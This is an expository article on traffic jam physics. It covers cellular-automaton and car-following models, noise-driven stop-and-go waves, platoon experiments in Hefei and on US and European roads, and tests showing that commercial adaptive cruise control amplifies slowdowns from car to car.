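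They then simulated the traffic flowing out of a very long jam. Far downstream, where all the cars had reached full speed, they stopped one car and let it pull away again. Sometimes the car behind had come too close by then and had to brake, and a jam grew. Once the jam had cleared, they stopped another car, and they repeated this for more than 60,000 jams.

Most of the jams were brief, but they had no typical lifetime. The probability of a jam lasting $t$ steps fell off as $t^{-3/2}$ over almost four orders of magnitude, up to the cutoff of a million steps. Under that law, one in ten of the jams that last at least 100 steps lasts at least 10,000, which is nearly three hours at the usual one second per step.

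Nagel and Paczuski explain the exponent by treating the jam as a queue that cars join at the back and leave at the front. The arriving traffic is itself the outflow of a jam, so on average cars arrive as fast as they leave, and the queue's length goes up and down at random. The jam ends when the length first returns to zero, and for such a random walk the time to the first return follows a $t^{-3/2}$ law. If the arriving traffic is slightly thinner, the queue tends to shrink, and very long lifetimes disappear. The longest lifetimes then grow with the inverse square of the distance to the critical density, so halving that distance makes the longest jams last four times as long.

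A follow-up paper, *Self-Organized Criticality and 1/f Noise in Traffic*, used an even smaller trigger, reducing one car's speed by a single unit. Large jams still occurred, from the same trigger as small ones, and the paper concludes that looking for the reasons for large jams makes no sense. That is true of the trigger, but thinner traffic would have shortened all the long jams.

The critical density in this model is about 0.0655 cars per cell, far below the 0.167 at which perfectly spaced cars could still all drive at full speed. Between these densities, smooth traffic would last forever if undisturbed, and existing jams never clear. Tadaki and colleagues inferred the same kind of metastable range from the Nagoya Dome, but the model's range is unrealistically large. Cars leave a jam in the model at about 40% of the highest possible flow, whereas Helbing's figure for real roads is about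 two thirds. One likely reason is the coin toss, as Schadschneider puts realistic values of $p$ at 0.1 to 0.2. Nagel and Paczuski also note that their largest jams would need more than 100 km of undisturbed road, which hardly exists.

They argue that cruise control and radar-based driving aids will reduce the small fluctuations of cars at full speed, and that this will move traffic closer to the critical state and make large jams more likely. Part of their reasoning is that frequent small jams interrupt one another, so each jam can last longer when there are few disturbances. But the argument depends on cars in a jam still hesitating and overbraking half the time, as they do in this model. It would apply to a system that steadied cars only at full speed and left erratic drivers in control in the queues. A system that also pulled away promptly and braked no more than necessary would remove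 the mechanism altogether, as the case of $p = 0$ shows.

### Instability or noise

Jams have different causes in the two models. The optimal velocity model has no randomness, but even flow is unstable, so any ripple, however small or rare, is enough to start a jam. In the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, a ripple doesn't grow by itself, and drivers' errors have to keep reinforcing it. This matters for automated cars because adjusting speed more quickly or gently removes instability, while reducing errors requires better sensors and steadier control.

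For a long time, the standard explanation was that random errors caused ripples, which the drivers' rule amplified because it was unstable or close to it. Later work has complicated this explanation. *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) summarises a 2017 result by Treiber and Kesting that random noise produces oscillations even where the model without noise is stable.

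*Langevin method for a continuous stochastic car-following model and its stability conditions* (2019) includes maps of the combinations of gap and noise strength that give stable flow. In one case, an optimal velocity rule with a sensitivity of 0.5 per second at low speed is just stable without noise, since $a - 2V'$ is 0.05 and stability requires a value above zero. With noise it is unstable, because the square of the noise strength is more than five times what the condition allows. The stable region is smaller if the average squared deviation must settle than if only almost every run must, because rare large excursions raise that average.

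In that example, the rule was already close to instability before the noise was added. Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic*, found that noise can also cause jams under a rule that is otherwise stable at every density and for every setting of its parameters. Their drivers aim for a fixed time gap and also respond to the speed of the car ahead, and they respond more strongly as the time gap gets shorter. The physicists simulated 22 such cars on a ring like the Japanese one and added random jolts to the acceleration. With weak jolts the flow stayed even. Above a certain strength, it switched abruptly to stop-and-go waves, which travelled backwards at about 5 metres per second (18 km/h), close to the speed of the wave on the real circuit.

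When they then reduced the noise, the waves survived at levels too low to have started them. When they reduced it further, the flow became even again before the noise reached zero. So the jam needed noise to continue as well as to start, unlike a jam caused by an unstable rule.

Dufour and colleagues explain this by comparison with a pendulum on a rigid rod, which can balance upside down instead of falling if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. Constant shaking can thus change which states are stable. In the traffic model, the jolts keep pushing the cars away from even spacing, into conditions where the drivers' responses differ, and the average effect favours the wave. To test this, they replaced part of the noise with a slow, regular push on each car. Once the push exceeded 0.55 metres per second squared, hardly any noise was needed to break the even flow.

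Noise does not have this effect on every rule. As they explain, noise of constant strength cannot change the stability of a linear rule, in which responses stay proportional to the error. In two of the other models they simulated, both nearly linear, the gaps varied only gradually more as the noise increased, with no sudden change. Korbmacher and colleagues instead added noise to the measured gap, as a distance sensor in bad weather might, and again got waves from the rule that is always stable in theory. They found that strengthening the drivers' responses and adding a constant push towards acceleration restored even flow.

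Waves can appear without any such switch. *Spontaneous wave formation in stochastic self-driven particle systems* (Friesen, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear rule in which each driver instantly takes up the speed that suits the spacing, so no delay can build up. The drivers' errors persist, so someone who is too slow now will probably still be too slow a few seconds later. On average the flow settles to even spacing, but at any moment it contains waves, which fade as new errors create others. The paper compares the simulation with soldiers walking in single file round a 27-metre loop in Germany in 2007. With 45 and 62 people, both quickly formed stop-and-go waves. The comparison is only visual, and people on foot can stop almost at once, so it supports the mechanism better for crowds than for cars.

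Dufour and colleagues argue that the circuit experiments support noise as the cause of the jams. The waves appeared after irregular waits of one to several minutes, and not in every session with the same number of cars, whereas a linear instability should make every ripple grow steadily from the start. This evidence is suggestive, but the drivers also changed between sessions, and a group that adjusts a little more slowly could become unstable while another stays stable. Dufour and colleagues accept that observations of traffic as a whole cannot separate the mechanisms, and plan virtual reality experiments that vary the drivers' delays and errors separately.

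The case for instability is stronger for cars with adaptive cruise control. Korbmacher and colleagues write that the response times of these systems seem too long to meet even the basic stability conditions. The noise results also matter to designers, because a control rule can pass the usual mathematical test for stability and still produce waves. The test only considers very small errors.

### What these drivers do not do

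In both models drivers respond only to the car directly ahead, and in the basic forms they use only its distance, not its speed. They cannot change lanes or leave the road. They all follow the same fixed rule, and none of them learns from earlier jams or becomes more cautious, as some of the students in the dome seemed to do.

The simulated drivers also do not optimise anything. In the optimal velocity model, despite its name, the modeller supplies the curve $V(h)$, and the driver does not weigh travel time against safety or anyone else's delay. In the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, drivers go as fast as the gap allows, which resembles self-interest, but they would do so even if it made every trip longer.

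So jams can form among drivers with no aims at all, though neither model can show whether self-interest would make them worse.

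## Jams on test tracks and open highways

A disturbance on an ordinary road passes each driver only once, unlike on a ring. How relevant the circuit jams are to motorways therefore depends on how much a disturbance grows in a single pass down a line of cars, which a group of Chinese researchers measured in 2013.

### Twenty-five cars behind a steady leader

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, sent 25 cars down a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban avenue in Hefei without traffic lights. In each run, the first driver held a set speed of 50, 40, 30, 20, 15 or about 7 km/h, the last being the car's speed with the driver's foot off the accelerator. The other 24 followed as they normally would, without overtaking, while satellite receivers logged every car's position and speed ten times a second. At the end of the road, the cars turned round,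 stopped, and started another run. *Experimental features of emissions and fuel consumption in a car-following platoon* (2023) lists 35 runs, 12 with the cars in one order and 23 in another.

The only disturbances in this line came from its drivers. In the fastest runs, cruise control kept the leader's speed steady, but the speeds of cars near the back still varied by more than 20 km/h. Behind a leader doing 15 km/h, some of these cars occasionally stopped completely, and behind the slowest leader they stopped from time to time throughout. Stop-and-go driving therefore appeared without a circular track, even though the lead car never stopped.

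The first follower also departed from the optimal velocity model, in which each speed has one matching spacing. In one run, this driver stayed about 15 metres behind the leader at 25 km/h for nearly three minutes, then let the distance grow to more than 30 metres while the speed hardly changed. At about 41 km/h, the spacing varied between 15 and 40 metres. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers may not care about spacing within a certain range as long as the car ahead is neither approaching nor receding, or that their preferred spacing may drift as they drive.

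They measured each car's unsteadiness by the standard deviation of its speed, which is how far the speed typically strays from its average. The standard deviation rose from the front of the line to the back. At the lowest lead speeds each car added about as much as the one before, but at higher lead speeds each car added less than the one before. Traffic researchers call this slowing increase concave growth.

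### Why the shape of the curve matters

Simple instability produces a curve that bends upwards, unlike the one from Hefei. In *Empirical analysis and simulation of the concave growth pattern of traffic oscillations*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2015) considered every model in which a driver's acceleration depends only on the gap, the driver's own speed and the speed of the car ahead. In such a model, each car multiplies a small disturbance by the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, the disturbance is 2.1 times its original size after 8 cars, 4.6 times after 16 and 9.8 times after 24. It grows by more with each car and levels off only when cars are stopping or reaching their top speed. Jiang and colleagues ran four standard models, including the optimal velocity model, with small random jolts added, and all four gave curves that bent upwards.

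Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability*, looked again at the Hefei recordings and found that drivers' acceleration tracked the difference in speed to the car ahead far more closely than it tracked the spacing. They therefore supposed that each driver copies the speed of the car ahead, with a random error. The speed of the $n$th follower is then the leader's speed plus $n$ independent errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so

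$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one driver's error. The fourth follower is twice as unsteady as the first, and the sixteenth four times. This curve is concave, and no driver in it amplifies anything.

The two mechanisms can work together. If each driver multiplies the unsteadiness of the car ahead by a factor $H$ and adds an independent error of size $\sigma$, the unsteadiness of the $n$th car is given by $\sigma_n^2 = H^2\sigma_{n-1}^2 + \sigma^2$. The table shows this unsteadiness as a multiple of one driver's error.

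| Factor $H$ | 4th follower | 9th | 16th | 24th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 1.05 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 9.6 |

If drivers damp disturbances slightly, the curve soon flattens. If they amplify them slightly, it stays close to a straight line over 24 cars, which is roughly how the slow Hefei runs looked. This calculation is approximate, since real drivers amplify slow and quick swings differently. But it suggests that instability alone can't explain the Hefei curves, while a mild instability that amplifies drivers' errors could.

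Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, reached a similar position by fitting one mechanism at a time to a Hefei run with the leader at 30 km/h. Instability alone gave the wrong shape, and it matched the size of the swings only if drivers were implausibly unstable. Random jolts had much the same effect as a threshold below which drivers do not notice they should adjust. Even so, they conclude that instability dominates on freeways, and that noise and thresholds matter more in slow traffic such as city streets and bicycle lanes. The Hefei data stop at 50 km/h because the road was too short for long runs at higher speeds, so they may describe city traffic better than freeway traffic.

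The remedy for jams depends on their cause. In the 2016 simulations by Tian and colleagues, the swings grew only slightly faster when drivers' reaction delay rose from half a second to two seconds, but much faster when drivers tolerated a wider range of gaps. If that is right, steadier gaps would help much more than quicker reflexes. Zhou and colleagues, working from the same 25-car experiment, take nearly the opposite view and credit human drivers' variable spacing with keeping traffic stable.

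### Fifty-one cars, and a critical speed

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental and Empirical Investigations of Traffic Flow Instability*, repeated the experiment with 51 cars. Unsteadiness again grew concavely along the line. Above a critical speed between 30 and 40 km/h, it stayed almost flat, which suggests stable traffic. Below that speed, traffic was unstable and could jam. Data from the Nanjing Airport Highway also suggested a critical speed. The researchers argue that speed predicts instability better than density, because drivers at the same speed can keep very different distances.

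A critical speed may help explain why drivers made waves on a ring but seemed to damp them in a line. The ring drivers aimed for 30 km/h, at the bottom of the range in which the Chinese lines became unsteady. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) also includes an experiment in which a circular track and a straight one gave equivalent results. In a second platoon experiment in the same paper, researchers asked drivers to follow closely. The drivers accelerated and braked much harder than in the first, but the growth of speed variation did not differ significantly.

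The finding of Zhou and colleagues concerns collective stability, in which speeds stay within bounds. This is a weaker property than string stability, which requires a disturbance to shrink from car to car. In the Hefei experiment, speed variation grew along the line, and cars stopped behind the slowest leaders. Human drivers may well do better than cruise control at some speeds, but those in Hefei did not smooth out every disturbance.

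### Do highway jams need a bottleneck?

The Hefei avenue had no merge, hill or narrowing, but the lead car drove more slowly than the drivers behind it wanted to go, and the experimenters call it a moving bottleneck. The experiment therefore shows how a queue behaves once it exists. It does not show that free traffic can turn into a queue without a cause, which many engineers doubt.

Daganzo, Cassidy and Bertini (1999) argued in *Possible explanations of phase transitions in highway traffic* that bottlenecks can explain traffic breakdowns. They were responding to the physicists Kerner and Rehborn, who had described breakdowns on a German motorway as random. Daganzo and colleagues pointed out that one of these breakdowns began just downstream of an on-ramp, after more cars had started to join, and closely resembled a queue in Toronto that they could explain. On the morning of 3 May 1995, cars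 passed a merge there at about 6,970 an hour for 12.5 minutes before a queue formed and the flow settled at an average of 6,470. At this merge and another in Toronto, queues always formed after a short period in which more cars arrived than the merge could carry for long.

The second German jam may also have had a cause, although it started away from any merge. It began beside an off-ramp, and the lanes nearest the exit slowed most. Daganzo and colleagues had seen the same thing in Hayward, California, where the queue for an exit backed up onto the freeway and then spread sideways until it blocked every regular lane. The traffic arriving from upstream was well below what the road could carry, so the slowdown would have been hard to explain without data from the ramp.

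They conclude that "instabilities are the result and not the cause of queues". In their view, this also applies to Treiterer's aerial photographs, the classic picture of a phantom jam. The cars in them were already slow and tightly packed when the wave appeared, so they take the photographs to show a wave inside a queue.

Daganzo and colleagues' argument is weakest in the second German case. They had no counts from the off-ramp, so they inferred from detectors on the main road that it was near capacity. They showed that an ordinary cause was possible, which is enough to undermine the claim that the jam was spontaneous but does not establish what happened. They also concede that their theory does not explain how disturbances begin or how fast they grow, and that nobody had yet followed one from start to finish. Jiang and colleagues give that gap as a reason for their experiment.

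The Japanese group, by contrast, regards a bottleneck as only a trigger. But the ring experiment cannot show that traffic on an open road often gets dense enough to jam without a bottleneck to compress it. If it rarely does, the two sides would mostly agree about where to expect a jam.

Boris Kerner's three-phase theory distinguishes free flow from two kinds of congestion, synchronised flow and wide moving jams. In synchronised flow, traffic is slow but keeps moving, speeds become similar across the lanes, and the downstream edge usually stays fixed at a bottleneck. A wide moving jam is a block of stopped traffic whose downstream edge moves upstream at a constant speed, even through bottlenecks. Traffic breaks down when free flow turns into synchronised flow. Wide moving jams come later, when small jams form within the synchronised flow, travel upstream, grow and merge.

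In Kerner's explanation of the breakdown, drivers who catch up with a slower car either match its speed or speed up and overtake. Overtaking keeps traffic flowing freely, but it gets harder as the road fills, and when too many drivers match speeds instead, a local slowdown spreads. Free flow is metastable in this account, so a bottleneck has a range of capacities, and traffic can break down one day at a flow rate that the same bottleneck carried on another.

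In Kerner's theory, drivers in synchronised flow accept a range of gaps at a given speed, and the Hefei drivers did too. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the rule of one gap per speed from their models, the growth became concave, and one of the altered models matched the measurements closely. This supports that part of the theory but gives little support to the rest, because the altered models let each driver's preferred gap change at random and do not need a separate phase of traffic. Much of the evidence for the theory also came from one German road, the A5, so *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (2010), by Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, tests Kerner's theory and its rivals against data from several German freeways.

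### Waves on real highways

Until recently, few recordings followed individual cars for long enough to test any of this. The best-known set covers 640 metres of the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles for 45 minutes in June 2005. In a 2015 paper, Tian, Jiang and colleagues picked nine waves from its leftmost lane and found that the unsteadiness grew concavely in all of them. After they shifted each wave sideways to line up its starting point, the nine fell on one curve, which also fitted the Hefei runs at 40 km/h. The curve reaches only about a quarter of its ceiling after 25 cars and half after about 64, so even the 51-car line was too short to show a wave's full growth. The match is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because shifting the waves sideways made it easier to fit them to one curve.

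The cameras on Interstate 24 in Tennessee cover about ten times that length, and Ji and colleagues used them to count waves by lane and by day. With a threshold of 15 mph, they counted 36 to 166 waves in each lane each day. The most waves came on a day when traffic averaged 27 mph, and the fewest on a day when it averaged 38 mph. On each of the six days, the lane nearest the ramps had more waves than the lane furthest from them, but its waves travelled less far and at less regular speeds. Ji and colleagues suggest that cars entering and leaving may be the reason.

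That pattern fits with ramps setting off many waves, but the evidence is indirect. Waves in the lane furthest from the ramps were fewer and longer, and the counts do not show where they began. A wave moving upstream at 12 mph crosses the 4.2-mile section in about 21 minutes, so some of the waves on camera presumably formed further down the road before reaching the section.

The edge where cars entered a wave moved 0.5 to 1.1 mph faster than the edge where they left it, depending on the lane, so a wave that crossed the whole section would grow by roughly 300 to 600 metres. Waves also merged and split. In one lane on one day, Ji and colleagues traced 170 leading edges, which belonged to 61 waves.

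These waves moved upstream at 12 to 13 mph (19 to 21 km/h), almost exactly the speed of the jam on the Japanese ring. Sugiyama and colleagues had treated a match like this as evidence that the two were the same phenomenon. Treiber and Kesting's calculations weaken that inference. They found that random jolts in stable traffic produce ripples that move back through the line at about 0.6 cars a second, essentially the same rate as waves in unstable traffic, so a wave's speed is little evidence of what started it. In their example, with cars travelling at 48 km/h, the ripples move upstream at 11 km/h.

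Waves were also much farther apart on the highway than on the ring. One wave on a 230-metre circle is equivalent to seven per mile, about ten times as many as usual on real roads. Drivers on I-24 have more time to recover between waves, although one car in the 2024 recordings went through eight slowdowns in less than four miles.

### What lane changes add

A driver who moves into a gap halves it for the driver behind, who has to brake. This is the most obvious trigger for a wave, and all sides of the dispute accept that it can start one. Daganzo and colleagues give a truck moving into a line of cars as an example of a disturbance that grows into a stoppage, and Treiber and Kesting cite lane changes near a bottleneck as a typical trigger for instability.

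There is less evidence on how much lane changes add once a wave exists. In one of the nine Los Angeles waves, two consecutive cars left the lane and the driver behind them accelerated hard, so that car's speed variation departed from the common curve. The effect was local, and Tian and colleagues concluded that lane changing does not alter the way waves grow. But they had chosen the lane furthest from the ramps and removed the cars that changed lanes, so their data were poorly suited to finding such an effect. They also suspect that the Hefei drivers left more room because nobody could cut in, which would have slowed the growth there. If so, the mere possibility of lane changes makes waves grow faster, because drivers follow more closely to keep others out.

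Lane changing fits Varga's idea of non-cooperative adaptation better than anything the drivers did on the ring, because the driver who moves over gets a faster lane while the drivers behind have to brake.

### What smoother traffic would save

Stop-and-go driving wastes fuel because cars repeatedly brake and accelerate. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) estimated how much, using weekday mornings on I-24 from May to July 2024. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips through the section from measured traffic speeds. For each, they computed a smoother trip that began and ended at the same places and times. The smoother car could not get ahead of the original or fall more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. They then used a US government emissions model to estimate the fuel use and pollution of both trips.

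Smoothing cut a car's carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8% to 14.1% on average, depending on the lane, and its nitrogen oxides by 29% to 36%. Trucks emitted 26% to 32% less carbon dioxide, because getting a heavy vehicle moving again takes so much energy. With space limited to 32 metres instead of 160, cars still emitted 6% to 11% less carbon dioxide.

Savings for cars averaged 11.6% over 40 days but varied between about 2.5% and 17.5%. The lowest figure was on a day when a crash or similar incident had closed several lanes further ahead, and the slowdowns were too long and deep for a modest gap to absorb. The highest was on days with only one or two waves per trip, when part of the saving came from steadier driving between waves. A shorter recording from a motorway in Italy gave only about 3%, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the Italian recording covered just over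 half a mile of each car's trip.

These figures describe what is possible for a driver who knows in advance exactly what the traffic will do, which real drivers don't. In earlier field tests, other cars also moved into the larger gaps, and impatient drivers followed too closely behind. But Ji and colleagues smoothed only one car at a time. A car that drives steadily also spares the cars behind it some braking, so many such cars might save more than estimated. An earlier trial on the same highway used 100 automated cars to smooth traffic.

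### How much congestion drivers make for themselves

Nobody has measured what share of real congestion consists of waves caused by drivers alone. The closest figure is the I-24 estimate that waves account for around an eighth of the fuel cars burn in slow morning traffic. But it covers waves of every origin, including those that began at a ramp or a closed lane, so the share due to drivers alone must be smaller.

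The estimate doesn't measure lost time, because every smoothed trip takes exactly as long as the original. Daganzo and colleagues would expect little difference in travel time anyway. If a merge lets through the same number of cars whether the queue behind it crawls steadily or stops and starts, the waves make the wait more unpleasant but not longer.

That holds only if the queue does not reduce the flow through the merge. In Toronto the flow fell by about 7% after the queue formed. If 6,970 cars an hour had kept arriving for an hour, that drop alone would have left 500 cars waiting, and the last of them would have lost between four and five minutes. Daganzo and colleagues treat the lower flow as the merge's real capacity and the higher one as a temporary excess. Helbing attributes the drop to drivers leaving longer gaps as they pull out of a queue. On that view, the drivers caused the delay,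 even though it occurred at the merge.

Current evidence suggests that the road usually determines where congestion begins, while drivers' reactions strongly affect how rough it becomes and perhaps have some effect on how long it lasts. Measuring these effects better would require tracing many waves back to their starting points, using data that include lane changes. The I-24 cameras record individual cars, but the tracks are fragmentary, so Ji and colleagues used averaged speeds, which don't show lane changes. They say their method would need only slight modifications to use the raw tracks.

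## Commercial adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) automates what the Hefei drivers did by eye and foot. A sensor measures the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, and a computer works the accelerator and brakes to hold the gap setting the driver has chosen. Although the system monitors the road continuously, in most tests so far lines of production cars using it have made small slowdowns bigger, as human drivers did on the Japanese ring.

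### An exact test for string stability

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues approximate production systems by a rule with two terms:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1\,(s - \eta - Tv) + k_2\,(v_a - v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead, $s$ the gap, $\eta$ the gap at rest and $T$ the time gap. The first term slows the car when the gap is shorter than $\eta + Tv$ and speeds it up when the gap is longer. The second term responds to the difference in speed between the two cars. With $k_1 = 0.2$ per second squared, the first term brakes the car at 2 metres per second squared when the gap is ten metres too short.

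If the speed of the car ahead oscillates slightly at angular frequency $\omega$, the follower's speed oscillates too. The gain, $G(\omega)$, is the amplitude of the follower's oscillation divided by that of the car ahead. A line of identical cars is string stable if $G(\omega) \le 1$ for every $\omega$, so that no oscillation grows from one car to the next.

The gap changes at the rate $v_a - v$, so differentiating the rule once removes $\eta$ and gives

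$$\ddot v + (k_1T + k_2)\,\dot v + k_1 v = k_2\,\dot v_a + k_1 v_a.$$

In a ripple, each time derivative multiplies the speed by $i\omega$. The squared gain is therefore

$$G(\omega)^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_1T + k_2)^2\omega^2}.$$

Multiplying out, $G$ is at most 1 exactly when $\omega^2 + k_1(k_1T^2 + 2k_2T - 2) \ge 0$. Slow ripples have $\omega$ close to zero, so this holds for all of them only if

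$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2.$$

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) use an equivalent condition in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. This condition also matches the one for the simulated ring, with $k_1T$ as the sensitivity and $1/T$ as the slope.

With a time gap of 1.5 seconds and both constants set to 0.2, the sum is $0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05$, about half of what stability requires. Ripples with a period longer than about 14 seconds grow, and shorter ones die out. The ripple that grows most has a period of about 21 seconds and gets 12% larger at each car. That is hardly noticeable from one car to the next, but it makes the ripple 2.2 times as large after 7 cars and 10 times as large after 20.

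Either raising the time gap to 2.3 seconds or raising $k_2$ to 0.52 makes this rule stable if sensing is instant. If the sensors report the gap and the other car's speed $\tau$ seconds late, the 2 on the right-hand side becomes $2 + 2\tau(k_1T + k_2)$ in the same calculation for slow ripples. In the example, a one-second delay raises the requirement from 2 to 3.

### Seven models from two makes

Gunter and colleagues could not see the code in the cars, so they inferred the rule from how the cars behaved. A lead car drove set patterns, such as a five-second drop from 55 to 49 mph, and a test car followed with its ACC on. They tested seven 2018 models from two makes at the closest and widest gap settings, and recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. For each model and setting, they found the values of $k_1$, $k_2$, $T$, $\eta$ and the sensing delay that best reproduced the speeds.

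All fourteen fitted rules were string unstable. With the published values, the sum in the no-delay condition lies between 0.30 and 0.89, while stability requires at least 2. The delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds increase the shortfall.

The researchers checked the result on the road with seven identical cars, all set to their shortest following distance, behind an automated lead car that could brake the same way each time. Once the line had settled at 50 mph, the lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front, and by the seventh car the 6 mph slowing had grown to 25 mph. That took the car below the 25 mph minimum of its ACC, so the system switched itself off and the driver took over.

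Growth from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars is about 23% per car, nearly twice the rate in the worked example. The fitted rule predicted less growth, with the last car slowing only to just under 34 mph, so the fitted rules may understate the problem. But this was a single model on one setting, and the findings for the other six depend on the fits. In simulations using those fits, the worst model failed in lines of more than four cars, meaning that a car ran out of gap or dropped below its ACC's minimum speed, while the best got through lines of 15.

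Engineers who measured three ACC cars in 2003 had already predicted that such cars would overshoot when the car ahead changed speed. In their earlier paper, Gunter and colleagues found a 2015 luxury electric sedan unstable at both its closest and widest following-distance settings, but noted that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. This is possible because, under the gain formula, an unstable rule amplifies slow ripples and shrinks quick ones.

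### Ten cars in Hungary

*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader test that the European Commission's research centre ran in October 2019. The researchers rented ten cars, including three Teslas, two Audis and a Toyota, and drove them in single file at a Hungarian proving ground. On the first day, the cars circled a nearly flat area 300 metres across. A robotic lead car held 30 or 40 km/h, braked, and sped up again.

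Ciuffo and colleagues compared the slowdown of the last car with that of the first follower. They also measured how much less traffic the line carried while speeding up than while slowing down. The flow figures in the table come from three example runs in which the lead car slowed from 40 to 20 km/h.

| Gap setting | Last car's slowdown compared with the first follower's | Flow lost while speeding up (cars per hour) |
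|---|---|---|
| Short | More than twice as large | 407 |
| Medium | About the same | 106 |
| Long | Nearly halved | 4 |

The wide setting was stable in the Hungarian tests, whereas every system in the American tests was unstable at every setting. Part of the difference is in how the studies defined stability. Ciuffo and colleagues counted a line as stable if its last car slowed less than the first follower did, while Gunter and colleagues required that no ripple of any length grow. Speeds were also much lower in Hungary, and at 30 km/h the wide setting could leave a gap of more than four seconds.

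The second day's course had curves and slopes, and the lead car held its speed with ordinary cruise control. No one braked on purpose. Where a descent turned into a climb, the followers slowed, and the slowdown grew from car to car. In one run at the short setting, the first car dropped to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. The long setting was still the least unstable, but it no longer damped the slowdowns overall. Ciuffo and colleagues conclude that the shape of a road can start waves in ACC traffic and may create new bottlenecks.

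Unlike the other cars, the Toyota seemed to damp slowdowns at every setting on both tracks. Its place in the line may have helped, and Ciuffo and colleagues want more tests before drawing conclusions. If the result holds, Toyota was already selling a string-stable system in 2019.

### Five hundred kilometres on Dutch motorways

*Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Knoop, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a 465-kilometre trip through the Netherlands by seven cars of four makes on 13 June 2018. Unlike cars on a proving ground, they drove among other traffic. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The drivers had been trained and had months of practice with their cars.

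To help keep the line together, the authorities let the cars stay in the left lane and drive about 10 km/h over the limit, so that they would not hold up faster traffic. The drivers chose the closest gap setting to keep others from cutting in. Knoop and colleagues still found it difficult to keep a line together in busy traffic. They judged the systems unsuitable for lines of more than three or four cars, because the car-following became unstable. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the changes in speed caused discomfort and even risks of rear-end collisions.

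The trip was a demonstration with incomplete data, and it produced no measured growth rate to compare with the American one. It does show that the instability appears in ordinary traffic, with trained drivers and cars of several brands in one line. The instability can also arise outside long convoys, because chains of four ACC cars will form by chance in Dutch traffic once enough people use the system.

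### A good plan, carried out slowly

Engineers have known for decades how to write a string-stable rule, yet few cars have one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, looked for the reason in Openpilot, open-source software that replaces a car's built-in ACC program. Such systems have two layers. A planner reads the radar about 20 times a second and sets a target speed or acceleration. A low-level controller turns that target into accelerator and brake commands about 100 times a second.

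One of Openpilot's planners is provably string stable for realistic settings, but in simulation the car could still amplify disturbances if the low-level controller was slow. The car falls behind its target, the gap drifts, and the planner then commands a larger correction. The controller also adds up past errors and applies extra power until they disappear, which helps the car climb hills but makes this problem worse. After a slow response the accumulated error is large, so the car keeps accelerating past the speed of the car ahead.

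They then drove a 2019 Honda Civic behind a human driver on a curvy road, using the same planner with a fast and a slow version of the controller. The fast version damped the leader's changes of speed, and the slow one amplified them. They tested each version on only one short drive, and the leader did not repeat the same manoeuvres, but the results agree with the simulations.

Under the delay formula, a slower response requires a larger $k_2$. The worked example needs a $k_2$ of 0.52 without delay. With a one-second delay it needs at least 2.1, which is more than six times the largest value that Gunter and colleagues fitted to any car. If the delay is as long as the time gap, no value of $k_2$ is enough.

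### Are the machines worse than people?

Unstable ACC could still improve traffic if it amplified disturbances less than people do, and Gunter and colleagues leave that possibility open. Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem*, an account of such a test, describes the systems as unable so far to overcome people's worst driving habits, but promising if manufacturers design them well.

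The 2026 comparison by Zhou and colleagues favours human drivers over adaptive cruise control (ACC). Their evidence that production systems keep a nearly constant time gap comes from 22 cars recorded in five European test campaigns. In their simulations, a line of ACC cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as human drivers did. Those multiples are doubtful because they come from one fitted system and because, in three of the four scenarios, the simulated cars' typical acceleration or braking was above 6 metres per second squared. That is emergency braking, and real drivers would have taken over long before it reached that level.

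*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) uses the same stability condition as above and reports that the constants fitted to commercial systems do not meet it. It models a car that balances holding a set speed against holding a gap, and finds that the line can become stable once the set speed has enough weight. Both 2026 papers use recordings that were public by 2021, so they describe older cars. New platoon tests on current models would show whether manufacturers have changed anything.

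### Why a fixed distance cannot work

Keeping the same following distance at every speed would fit the most cars onto a road. This means setting $T$ to zero in the rule above. The stability condition then becomes $0 \ge 2$, which no choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$ can satisfy.

The cause is the same overshoot as in the optimal velocity model, in which a follower that reacts late has to go slower than the car ahead to regain lost distance. A car that keeps a fixed distance has to regain all of it. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car should follow about four metres closer when it slows by 6 mph, so it doesn't have to regain those four metres.

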